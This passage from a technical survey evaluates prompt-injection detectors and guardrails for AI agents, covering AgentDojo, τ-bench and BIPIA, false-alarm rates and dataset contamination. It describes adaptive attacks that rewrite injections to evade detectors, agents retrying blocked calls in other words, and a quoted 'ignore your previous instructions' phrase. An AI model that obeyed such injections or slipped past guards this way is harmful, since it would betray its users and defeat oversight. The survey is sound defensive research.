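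The value of *n* also depends on where the guardrail is placed. StepGuard checked an average of 4.22 tool calls per AgentDojo task, so a 1% false-positive rate would interrupt about 4% of tasks. A text classifier that reads 512 tokens at a time has to check a 5,000-token page in ten pieces, and each piece could trigger a false alarm.

A true-positive rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rate, because any detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has shifted to injected text, comes close to doing this in tests by Geng and colleagues. It kept the average attack success rate at or below 1% across 13 datasets, but cut the average score on clean tasks from 74% to 15%.

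To compare detectors fairly, a tester can adjust their thresholds until all have the same low false-positive rate, then compare how many attacks they catch. The usual rate of 1% may be too high for agents that read many items. For 95% of fifty-item tasks to finish without a false alarm, the rate can be at most about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run about 3,000 benign items without a single false alarm. DriftNet flagged six of 204 hard negatives, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate on such items between about 1.4% and 6.3%.

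### Attacks that get past both the guardrail and the agent

Now suppose that an unguarded agent obeys 20% of injections, and that a guardrail flags 90% of them. Out of 1,000 attacks, the agent would obey 200 and the guardrail would miss 100. An attack succeeds only if it belongs to both groups:

*guarded ASR = P(agent obeys) × P(guardrail misses | agent obeys)*

If the guardrail is equally likely to miss attacks the agent obeys and attacks it resists, the agent obeys 20% of the 100 missed attacks, and the guarded ASR is 2%. The guarded ASR could be as high as 10%, if the agent obeys all 100, or as low as zero, if it resists them all. In general, for an unguarded ASR of *a* and a true-positive rate of *t*, the guarded ASR lies between max(0, *a* − *t*) and min(*a*, 1 − *t*).

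With simple fixed attacks, whether an injection gets past the guardrail may be nearly independent of whether it works. In Biswas's tests on the larger model, 26% of injections both got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked, compared with the 28% that independence would predict. For PromptGuard 2, the observed rate was 25% and the predicted rate was 23%.

An attacker who can try again will look for an injection that both evades the defence and works on the target. Geng and colleagues built an attack that does this by having a language model rewrite failed injections. If the defence detected the last version, the model makes the next one subtler, and if the target ignored it, the model makes it more forceful. Without a defence, the average success rate rose from 56% for plain injections to 99% for rewritten ones. With PIGuard, it rose from 27% to 79%. PIGuard thus prevented about half of the successes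 for plain injections and about a fifth for rewritten ones.

If the same attacks run live with and without a guardrail, 1 − (guarded ASR ÷ unguarded ASR) estimates the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guardrail stopped. This share can differ a lot from the guardrail's true-positive rate on all injections, because the agent would have ignored many of them anyway.

### Recorded runs and live runs

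A tester can run the agent once without a guardrail, save everything it read and did, and give the saved items to each guardrail afterwards. Alternatively, the tester can run the guardrail live, so that its verdicts take effect.

Recorded scoring takes less compute, and every guardrail judges the same items, so chance variation in the agent can't affect the comparison. It is also exact for a deployment that ends the task at the first flag, because the run is the same with or without the guardrail until then. The tester only has to find the first flag and check whether it came before the attacker's action, since a flag at step 5 can't stop an email sent at step 4.

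For any other response to a flag, the recording is valid only up to the first flag. If the deployment removes a page and lets the agent carry on, the agent will do something that isn't in the recording.

The results in *StepGuard* suggest that static and live tests of a guardrail can disagree widely. One of its static tests uses recorded tool calls derived from AgentDojo. The accuracy and F1 of ShieldAgent, an earlier guard model, imply that it caught roughly 95% of the unsafe calls in this test and wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe ones. At those rates, it should stop almost every attack and make many tasks fail. When ShieldAgent guarded a live agent on AgentDojo, however, the attack success rate fell only from 25.1% to 18.1%, and utility only from 89.7% to 85.3%.

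One possible explanation is that a live agent can retry a blocked call. If the guard blocks a harmless call, the agent can propose it in another form and still finish the task. An agent under an attacker's influence can do the same with a harmful call. The recorded calls may also differ from those the live agent made, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of retries.

### What happens after a flag

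The response to a flag is part of what a live test measures. In the hotel scenario, the options would work out as follows:

| Response | If the review is planted | If the flag is a false alarm | Can a recording score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The attack and the user's task both fail | The user's task fails | Yes |
| Drop the content and continue | The agent may lose Hotel Almada's price along with the review | Same loss, with no benefit | No |
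| Ask the user | The result depends on the answer | The user has to answer a needless question | Only with assumptions about the answer |
| Block the action and let the agent retry | The agent may return to the task or repeat the attack in other words | The agent may find another way to finish | No |

Asking the user is the hardest guardrail response to test, because someone has to play the user. A tester could run the scenario once with a simulated user who approves everything, so that the questions stop no attacks, and once with one who refuses everything, so that each question has the same effect as a block. The number of questions per task also matters, because people who are asked many may stop reading them.

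StepGuard uses the last option. It replaces a blocked call with a message asking the agent to reconsider, without revealing the guard's own reasoning. The live tests put it and three other guards in front of the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Utility here means the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack:

| Guard | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn ASR | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
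| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

*StepGuard* reports a 77.3% reduction in mean ASR and a 2.8-point loss in mean utility, but the results differ widely between benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the guard prevented about 95% of the successful attacks with no visible loss of utility. On AgentDyn, where every task contains a helpful instruction, it prevented 56% and reduced the agent's utility by 6.6 points, or about four of the 60 tasks. The attacks were not adaptive. The published utility figures also exclude tasks under attack, so the results don't show how often the agent recovered after the guard blocked a real attack.

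StepGuard is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra training, so the third and fifth rows also show what the training added. Part of that training aimed to balance false alarms against misses. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced a guard that accepted 75.3% of safe cases on static tests. A modified method, which gave more weight to whichever class the guard was getting wrong more often, raised this to 78.4%. The gain in live utility was larger, at 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while ASR rose by only 0.3 points on each. Overall static accuracy improved by only 0.7 points, so a developer relying on it would have had little reason to prefer the second guard.

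Checking each call took 0.6 seconds on average. This added about 2.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, or 7% of its total time.

### When a flag ends in a rejection

PIArena treats a flag from a detector as final, and returns a fixed rejection message. Geng and colleagues therefore give no utility under attack for detectors, and the results on agent benchmarks contain only the success rate of the attacks. The last column below comes from their separate tests on 13 static datasets, such as question answering and summarising, without an attack:

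| Detector | InjecAgent ASR | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn ASR | WASP pages ASR | Clean score, static tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% | 55% |
| PromptGuard (original version) | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% | 66% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 72% |

In the AgentDyn tests by Li and colleagues, an agent guarded by PIGuard completed only a tenth of its tasks even without an attack. Yet PIGuard lets through few attacks outside AgentDojo and lowers clean performance on static documents by only two points. The static score did not show the problem, probably because those documents seldom contain instructions that the model needs to follow.

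For the WASP column, Geng and colleagues replaced the working website with a single page for each of the 84 test cases, the first page that contains the injection. The model responds to this page once. A keyword check tests whether it chose a correct action for the user, and a GPT-4o judge assesses whether the attack diverted it. This makes WASP much easier to run, but the agent never has to carry out the full attack. In the original benchmark, diverted agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal. Using a single page also removes most of the benign content that could trigger false alarms, so a false-alarm rate of 0% here is weaker evidence than 0% in a full browsing session.

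Some defences in PIArena try to remove only the injected text, which can preserve more of the task than a rejection does. On AgentDojo, PISanitizer cut the ASR from 42% to 7% and raised utility under attack from 52% to 63%. On AgentDyn it cut the ASR by a similar amount, but utility fell from 56% to 43%. On the WASP pages it had no effect, leaving the ASR at 38%. DataFilter, another defence of this kind, raised utility on AgentDojo to 68% but reduced it on the WASP pages from 62% to 6%.

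### Content that the task needed

Removing text can damage a task even when the agent appears to finish it. Suppose the user asks the agent to translate all the reviews on Hotel Almada's page. The agent shouldn't obey the planted sentence, but a faithful translation has to include it. Attack success is zero whether the agent translates the sentence or silently leaves it out.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote test cases in which executing an injection, processing it as data and ignoring it produce different outputs. In one, a model has to list the universities mentioned in a document that contains the injected question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has executed the injection, one that adds Stanford to the list has processed it as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. Security is the share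 of cases in which the model doesn't execute the injection, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the injected text.

They then adapted 252 tool-use scenarios from InjecAgent. Here, execution means calling a tool that the attacker controls:

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 53.2% |
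| SecAlign 70B | 98.0% | 31.7% |
| SecAlign 8B | 94.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 40.9% |

The first three models tie on security but differ by almost 20 points on fidelity. The SecAlign models are Llama models trained to resist injections, so they are not guardrails in the sense used here. Relative to the ordinary Llama models, the 70B SecAlign model scored 26 points higher on security and 12 lower on fidelity, while the 8B model scored 21 higher on security and 4 lower on fidelity. Hermon and colleagues say that SecAlign gains security largely by suppressing the injected text. In these scenarios, however, most of the SecAlign models' shortfall in fidelity was already present in the ordinary models.

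Hermon and colleagues' fidelity measure can be misleading when a guardrail can stop a task. A refusal counts as neither processed nor ignored, so a guardrail that refused every task could score 100% on both security and fidelity. They also define a stricter measure, safe processing, which is the share of cases in which the model handles the text as data without executing it. A refusal does not count as safe processing.

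How much fidelity is worth giving up depends on the deployment. If *α* is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, removing it has the lower expected cost when

*α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)*

where *C_fid* is the cost of losing harmless text and *C_sec* the cost of a successful attack. If the two cost the same, the guardrail should remove text that is more than 50% likely to be an attack. For an agent that can make payments, a successful attack might cost 99 times as much as a lost passage, and the threshold drops to 1%. Using this rule directly requires scores that are real probabilities, which the detectors in Biswas's study did not provide.

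### Developers' results with safeguards on and off

A developer can run the comparison that best isolates a guardrail's contribution, with the same model and attacks and the safeguards switched on or off. Anthropic did this for browser use with four earlier models. Its attacker adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each environment:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
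|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards prevented only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, while the improved safeguards prevented more than four in five. A reader who saw only the final rate with the old safeguards might have credited them with most of the protection.

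Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's system card describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, an "auto mode" that adds a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. TechFeed reports a browser attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards and no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks with auto mode.

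The number doesn't fully support that headline. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The two published figures may also measure different things, because 3.70% of 129 is not a whole number, so that figure probably counts attempts rather than scenarios. Auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier, so the zero can't be credited to either one alone. The attack rate also doesn't measure how many harmless tasks auto mode interrupts.

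The system card's results for coding agents are more detailed. They count both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one of 200 attempts did:

| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.41% | 0.18% | 8 | 4 |
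| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 | 26 |

The probes reduced successful attempts by 56% to 76%. The reduction was 76% for Opus 4.8 without thinking, but an attacker with 200 tries still broke 26 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes. Repeated attempts help less against Opus 5. If every attempt had the same 0.18% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 12 scenarios, but it broke only four, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios with older models, so one trained against Opus 5 and its probes might do better.

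Results also vary with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking enabled, the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Comparisons between developers rarely separate the model from its safeguards. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may include safeguards.

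## Transfer from prompt datasets to the tool outputs agents read

An agent's detector mostly reads tool outputs rather than prompts. These are usually records, lists and short confirmations in a machine format such as YAML or JSON. The public datasets that teams use to choose a detector usually contain chat prompts or documents with planted instructions, so a good score on them may not carry over to tool outputs.

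*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 post by Mozilla.ai, is an example of how teams make this choice. Mozilla.ai ran ten detection models on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% in tables. However, the harmless items in the test were 11,248 prompts from another dataset, so a detector could score well just by telling emails from prompts. The published precision and recall also imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts.

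Liu tested PIGuard and other detectors on BIPIA as well, but added tool outputs from two agent benchmarks.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu ran the correct tool calls stored with each AgentDojo task in order, with no model and no injection, and recorded each output exactly as an agent would have received it. In this procedure, called clean replay, the environment contains no attacker text, so every output is benign and nobody has to judge it. The 97 tasks gave 339 outputs, about 3.5 per task.

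To get injected outputs, Liu placed an attack at every point where an attacker could write, ran the same calls again, and compared each output with its clean version. If *cᵢ* is the clean output of call *i* and *aᵢ* its output in the attacked environment, then

*label(i) = injected if aᵢ ≠ cᵢ, otherwise benign*

This method is called differential replay. In the hotel scenario, the page with the planted review would differ from its clean version, so it would count as injected. The message confirming that the agent had saved a note would be the same in both runs, so it would count as benign.

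Liu first tried to label the outputs by searching each one for the attack string. This failed because AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it converts an output to YAML, so the strings no longer matched. The search labeled every output containing one of the standard multi-line attacks as benign, so correct detections of those attacks would have counted as false alarms.

Replay follows only the correct path, whereas a live agent takes wrong turns and retries calls. The clean and injected versions of an output can also differ by more than the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo bill in which the planted text overwrites the information the agent needs to pay it. This probably matters little to a detector, but the agent cannot complete the task with or without a guardrail.

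The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. It has no entry point for an attacker, so Liu created one in the product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The attacks came from InjecAgent.

| Test set | Benign | Injected | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tool outputs (YAML) | 585 | 432 | Three of AgentDojo's templates |
| τ-bench tool outputs (JSON) | 1,533 | 584 | 62 instructions from InjecAgent |
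| BIPIA emails, tables and code | 1,200 | 2,435 | BIPIA's test half |

Liu ran fifteen released detectors on these sets, ranging from 2023 text classifiers to 2026 models designed for agent inputs. Liu prompted two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to act as judges.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

These are the shares of injections that seven of the detectors and both judges caught when the threshold allowed a 1% false-positive rate on the same set:

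| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

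A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have picked one of the worst detectors for AgentDojo. Testing on one agent benchmark wouldn't have been enough either, because Prismor does well on AgentDojo but badly on τ-bench, and Sheltron does the reverse.

Liu measures the agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ (which has nothing to do with τ-bench). Take every pair of detectors, and let *C* be the number of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

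*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no relation. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ is 0.01, so BIPIA predicts which of two detectors will do better on AgentDojo about as well as a coin toss. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ is 0.28, which corresponds to agreement on about 64% of the 105 detector pairs. Neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the sample has only fifteen detectors, several of them versions of the same product, so the two agent benchmarks could still be moderately related.

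At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73% of AgentDojo's injections, but it also flagged 20% of the benign outputs. The tool that changes a password returns only a short "Password updated" message, and PIGuard gave this the maximum score of 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets nearly all the attacks through, which explains PIGuard's 2.1%.

The AgentDojo figures also depend on very few benign outputs. An output counts as benign only if it is identical to the clean version, so the same outputs recur under each of the three attack templates. The counts imply that the 585 benign items are 195 outputs repeated three times, so at a 1% false-positive rate a detector can flag only one or two of the 195. The 95% interval around the Llama judge's 55.3% runs from 27% to 75%, which Liu attributes to a few high-scoring benign outputs. PIGuard's interval is much narrower,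 from 0% to 4.4%.

Liu chose each threshold using the test data, which favours the detectors. Anyone deploying a detector would have to choose the threshold in advance, and Biswas found that thresholds can transfer poorly.

### False alarms and blocked tasks

False-positive rates carried over much better than detection. At the default thresholds, they ranged from zero to 78.5% on AgentDojo's clean outputs and from zero to 93.1% on τ-bench's. Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks was 0.67, which means they ordered about 84% of pairs the same way.

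Detectors' false-alarm rates on ordinary text poorly predicted their rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel wrongly flagged 18.2% of a mix of web pages, emails and software documentation, but 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. The formula for false alarms over a whole task, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, predicts this share from the rate per output. Here *n* is the average number of outputs per task:

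| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Outputs per task | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 3.5 | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 3.5 | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI-v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 2.3 | 92% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 2.3 | 23% | 20.9% |

The prediction is too high each time, partly because tasks differ in length. Suppose a detector has a 30% chance of flagging each output, independently of the others. Two tasks with 3.5 outputs each would have a 71% chance of a false alarm, but if one had a single output and the other had six, the average chance would be 59%. The short task would usually avoid a false alarm, and additional alarms on the long task wouldn't matter because a task can be blocked only once.

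PIGuard blocked fewer AgentDojo tasks than ProtectAI-v2, although it raised nearly as many false alarms. The percentages imply that PIGuard's 100 false alarms fell in 58 tasks and ProtectAI-v2's 102 in 67. Length can't explain the difference, because both screened the same tasks. PIGuard's false alarms were more concentrated, perhaps because it reacts to a type of output that some tasks produce repeatedly. The 95% intervals for the share of tasks blocked (51–70% for PIGuard and 60–78% for ProtectAI-v2) overlap, so part of the difference may be chance.

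Some deployments drop flagged outputs and let the agent continue, so a blocked task can still be completed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that in live AgentDojo runs under attack, agents behind a detector completed 17% to 32% of tasks, depending on the model. With a defence that repeats the user's request, they completed 29% to 70%.

The AgentDojo detection figures also omit the most telling false alarms, which are those on clean versions of the 144 outputs that carried an injection, such as the hotel page with an ordinary review. The benign half of that test contains only outputs where an attacker can't write. Liu's other counts give the false-alarm rates on these clean versions by subtraction. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 100 of all 339 clean outputs but only 39 of the 195 where an attacker can't write, so it must have flagged 61 of the other 144, or 42%. ProtectAI-v2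 flagged 44% of those 144 and 59% of the injected versions, so planting an attack made little difference to how often it flagged an output. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean outputs.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for BIPIA. Liu searched for the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 of each clean document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. The search found matches for 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, and 22% of its clean code samples.

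The 95.1% detection rate comes only from attacks in BIPIA's test half, none of which appeared in PIGuard's training data. Including both halves would have raised it to 97.9%. PIGuard got its score by training on attacks from the same generator, planted in the same kinds of documents, rather than by memorising the test attacks. A developer who checked only for copied attacks would have missed this similarity.

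*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports something similar for a guardrail that screens prompts. Its developers found that 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a content-safety benchmark, overlapped with their training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed the F1 score from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Their audit also shows that searches for overlap can easily miss translated copies. A Russian set of prompt injections had a 27.1% overlap with the training data, while an English translation of the same items had a 0.07% overlap.

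Finding no overlap between a guardrail's training data and a test is weak evidence that the test is new to the guardrail. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) checked the training data of an agent guardrail called Tri-Guard against two benchmarks and found no shared passages of ten or more words. This rules out copying, but the training data could still contain items produced by a generator similar to the one behind the benchmarks. Searching only the fine-tuning data also misses any test items in the underlying language model's pretraining data. In *Gate AI* (2026), the vendor of a detector argues that BIPIA and other popular datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of every modern detector, including its own.

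*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrails for harmful content and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. It treats the drop as a possible sign of contamination, but the new prompts may also just have been harder, or less like the guardrails' training data.

Horizon-Labs was the only other detector whose training data Liu could audit. Its developers published the script that assembles its training set, which includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in those five datasets, yet Horizon-Labs still led on both agent benchmarks.

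### The form of the input and the wording of the attack

PIGuard's training data contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts that pair the attack with a generic task. In the τ-bench test, all 62 appear inside product names in tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. If it had learned to recognise the wording wherever it occurs, it should have done better on the attacks it had trained on.

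Liu concludes that where a detector works depends on the form of its training inputs, not on overlap in attack wording. The comparison supports only part of this. It suggests that familiar wording doesn't help much in unfamiliar surroundings, but a ten-point benefit could have gone unnoticed. The nine unseen attacks account for roughly 90 of the 584 outputs, and they may happen to be easier to detect. The comparison also can't show that training on tool outputs would have helped more, because it doesn't vary the form of the training inputs.

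Horizon-Labs is the best evidence for that second claim, although it also differs from PIGuard in its size, its underlying model and the rest of its training data. Other detectors fit the claim less well:

- PromptGuard 2's documentation mentions no training on agent inputs, yet both versions caught more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms.
- Sheltron did train on agent inputs, and it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections.
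- Prismor trained on prompts and caught 72.2% of them. Liu suggests that this is because AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly ("ignore your previous instructions"), as ordinary prompt injections do. That is an explanation based on wording.

The benchmarks also differ in the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo, the attacker always wants the agent to take an action, such as making a payment. In many BIPIA attacks, the goal is to make the model do an unrelated harmless task or change how it answers. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated-task attacks, PromptGuard's original version caught 39%, and every other method Liu broke down by goal caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of BIPIA's two kinds of code attack but 1% of the attacks that change the answer, probably because its prompt covered only unrequested actions and tasks. Part of the gap between BIPIA and AgentDojo may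 therefore come from the attack goals rather than the format.

Format affects false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's YAML and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labeling text as a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

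This sensitivity limits what the study can predict about web agents. Both agent benchmarks are simulations that return tidy records from invented databases, while a web page also contains menus, scripts and advertisements. Liu expects the absolute figures to change in real use, but expects the same detectors to raise too many false alarms and the detectors made for agents to still outperform the others. Using product names as the entry point may also have favoured some detectors over others.

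### Attention patterns on AgentDojo

Detectors that read a model's internals don't necessarily avoid the problem. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker, whose designers claim that it works across datasets without retraining. A language model has many attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier text. For one head, Attention Tracker computes

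*focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))*

where *A(I)* is the attention on the user's instruction and *A(D)* the attention on the data. It averages this over a few selected heads and flags an injection if the average is low.

The average AUC over five models was 0.97 on deepset, a set of short standalone prompts, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that Attention Tracker stopped most attacks only by rejecting harmless text as well. Choosing the attention heads with AgentDojo data raised the AUC only to 0.62.

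Kawasaki and Lee therefore built a classifier called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own weight. A head's weight depends on how far its average focus differs between attacked and benign examples, relative to how much it varies within each group. AttnDA's AUC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when they trained it on AgentDojo, but between 0.62 and 0.65 when they trained it on deepset, InjecAgent or the LLMail email attacks. A more conventional classifier based on the model's hidden states did worse, with an AUC of 0.91 after training on AgentDojo and between 0.54 and 0.59 after training on the others.

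The attention weights offer a possible explanation. In one of the models, Qwen2-1.5B, attacks from deepset and LLMail reduced focus on the user's instruction in nearly all the attention heads that mattered, as Attention Tracker assumes. On AgentDojo, focus rose in 42% of heads, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards those heads.

Choosing the variant with the best in-domain score can make transfer worse. On the same model, a version of AttnDA that also accounts for how heads in the same layer vary together had an AUC of 0.98 on AgentDojo after training there. On the other three datasets it scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.26, the last two worse than guessing. The standard version scored 0.88 on AgentDojo and between 0.81 and 0.86 on the others.

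These AgentDojo results come from only 51 samples in two of its four applications, so the exact values are unreliable. When AttnDA is trained and tested on AgentDojo, the 95% interval for its AUC is 0.84 to 1.00. The gap between that and about 0.65 is probably real, but AUC doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier would catch at a low false-positive rate.

### Probes that learn the conversation

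*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data, because it keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the training examples. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and trained probes on the models' hidden states to detect when the agent had just read an injection.

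The benign examples for such a probe usually come from other moments in the same attacked runs, earlier or later in the conversation, when the agent has often just read less text. Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline that uses only seven numbers, such as the step count and the length of the latest tool output, and no information from the model or the words themselves. Its AUC was 0.96–0.98 on applications from its training data and 0.91–0.96 on new ones, close to the real probes' 0.97–1.00. Its AUC fell to 0.65–0.75 when the benign examples were matched clean ones from the same point in the task.

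To fix the probes, they added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data. A look-alike is a hard negative that uses the same formatted block as the attack, with the same sign-off in the user's name, but contains only a harmless notice (for example, that a meeting has moved). They also added attacks without the formatting. The table gives the median results over the six models:

| Probe and training data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
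|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications seen in training** | | | |
| Standard probe, usual data | 80% | 98% | 79% |
| New classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 91% |
| New classifier, added data | 17% | 11% | 95% |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Standard probe, usual data | 70% | 94% | 80% |
| New classifier, usual data | 39% | 81% | 69% |
| New classifier, added data | 6% | 10% | 82% |

The table shows false alarms at the default threshold. The last column covers only attacks that the agent fell for, and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications.

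The second and third rows of each group differ only in the added data, which removed most of the false alarms. The usual test couldn't have revealed this difference, because all these probes had an AUC near 1.00 on it in the familiar applications. The point in the conversation that the added examples came from also mattered. In one comparison, adding the clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

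Detection in new applications was less reliable. The improved probe caught 96% of attacks for Qwen3-8B and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins. At the default threshold, it flagged a median of 58% of attacks without the special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple word-count filter on the latest tool output, and its results qualify Liu's conclusion about wording. In new applications, it distinguished formatted attacks from their clean counterparts with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.78 when the same requests appeared without the formatting. The filter had never seen data from the new applications, but it had seen AgentDojo's attack template, which is the same in all of them. Familiar wording can therefore help a filter a great deal if the attacker reuses it, but a real attacker has no reason to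 do so.

With the threshold set on the training applications, the filter flagged only 38% of successful attacks in new applications. With a threshold set to flag 1% of the new application's own harmless outputs, it flagged 87%. Resetting the threshold this way doesn't help every detector, since the improved probe's detection rate fell from 82% to 74%. But resetting requires no examples of attacks, only harmless outputs, which clean replay can provide.

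### AlignSentinel's cross-domain test

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer with another attention-based detector. The detector uses the attention between every word of a tool output and every word of the user's request, across all heads, to sort the output into one of three classes: no instruction, an instruction that fits the user's task, or an instruction that conflicts with it. Only the last counts as an injection, so advice to try a coupon at checkout should pass if the user asked for coupons.

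The test data cover eight domains, including coding, shopping and the web, with ten invented agents in each. Jia and colleagues trained the detector on four domains, tested it on the other four, and then swapped the groups. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the better of two versions of the detector missed at most 1% of indirect injections and raised almost no false alarms, whichever group it was trained on.

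Their split holds out topics, but GPT-4o wrote the agents, requests, tool outputs and injections for all eight domains, following the same instructions. Any habits of GPT-4o that distinguish its attacks from its benign outputs would therefore appear on both sides of the split. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the held-out data come from a dataset made by someone else. The benign outputs and the injections also come from separate requests to GPT-4o, and some of the injected items contain no ordinary content, which makes them easier to recognise.

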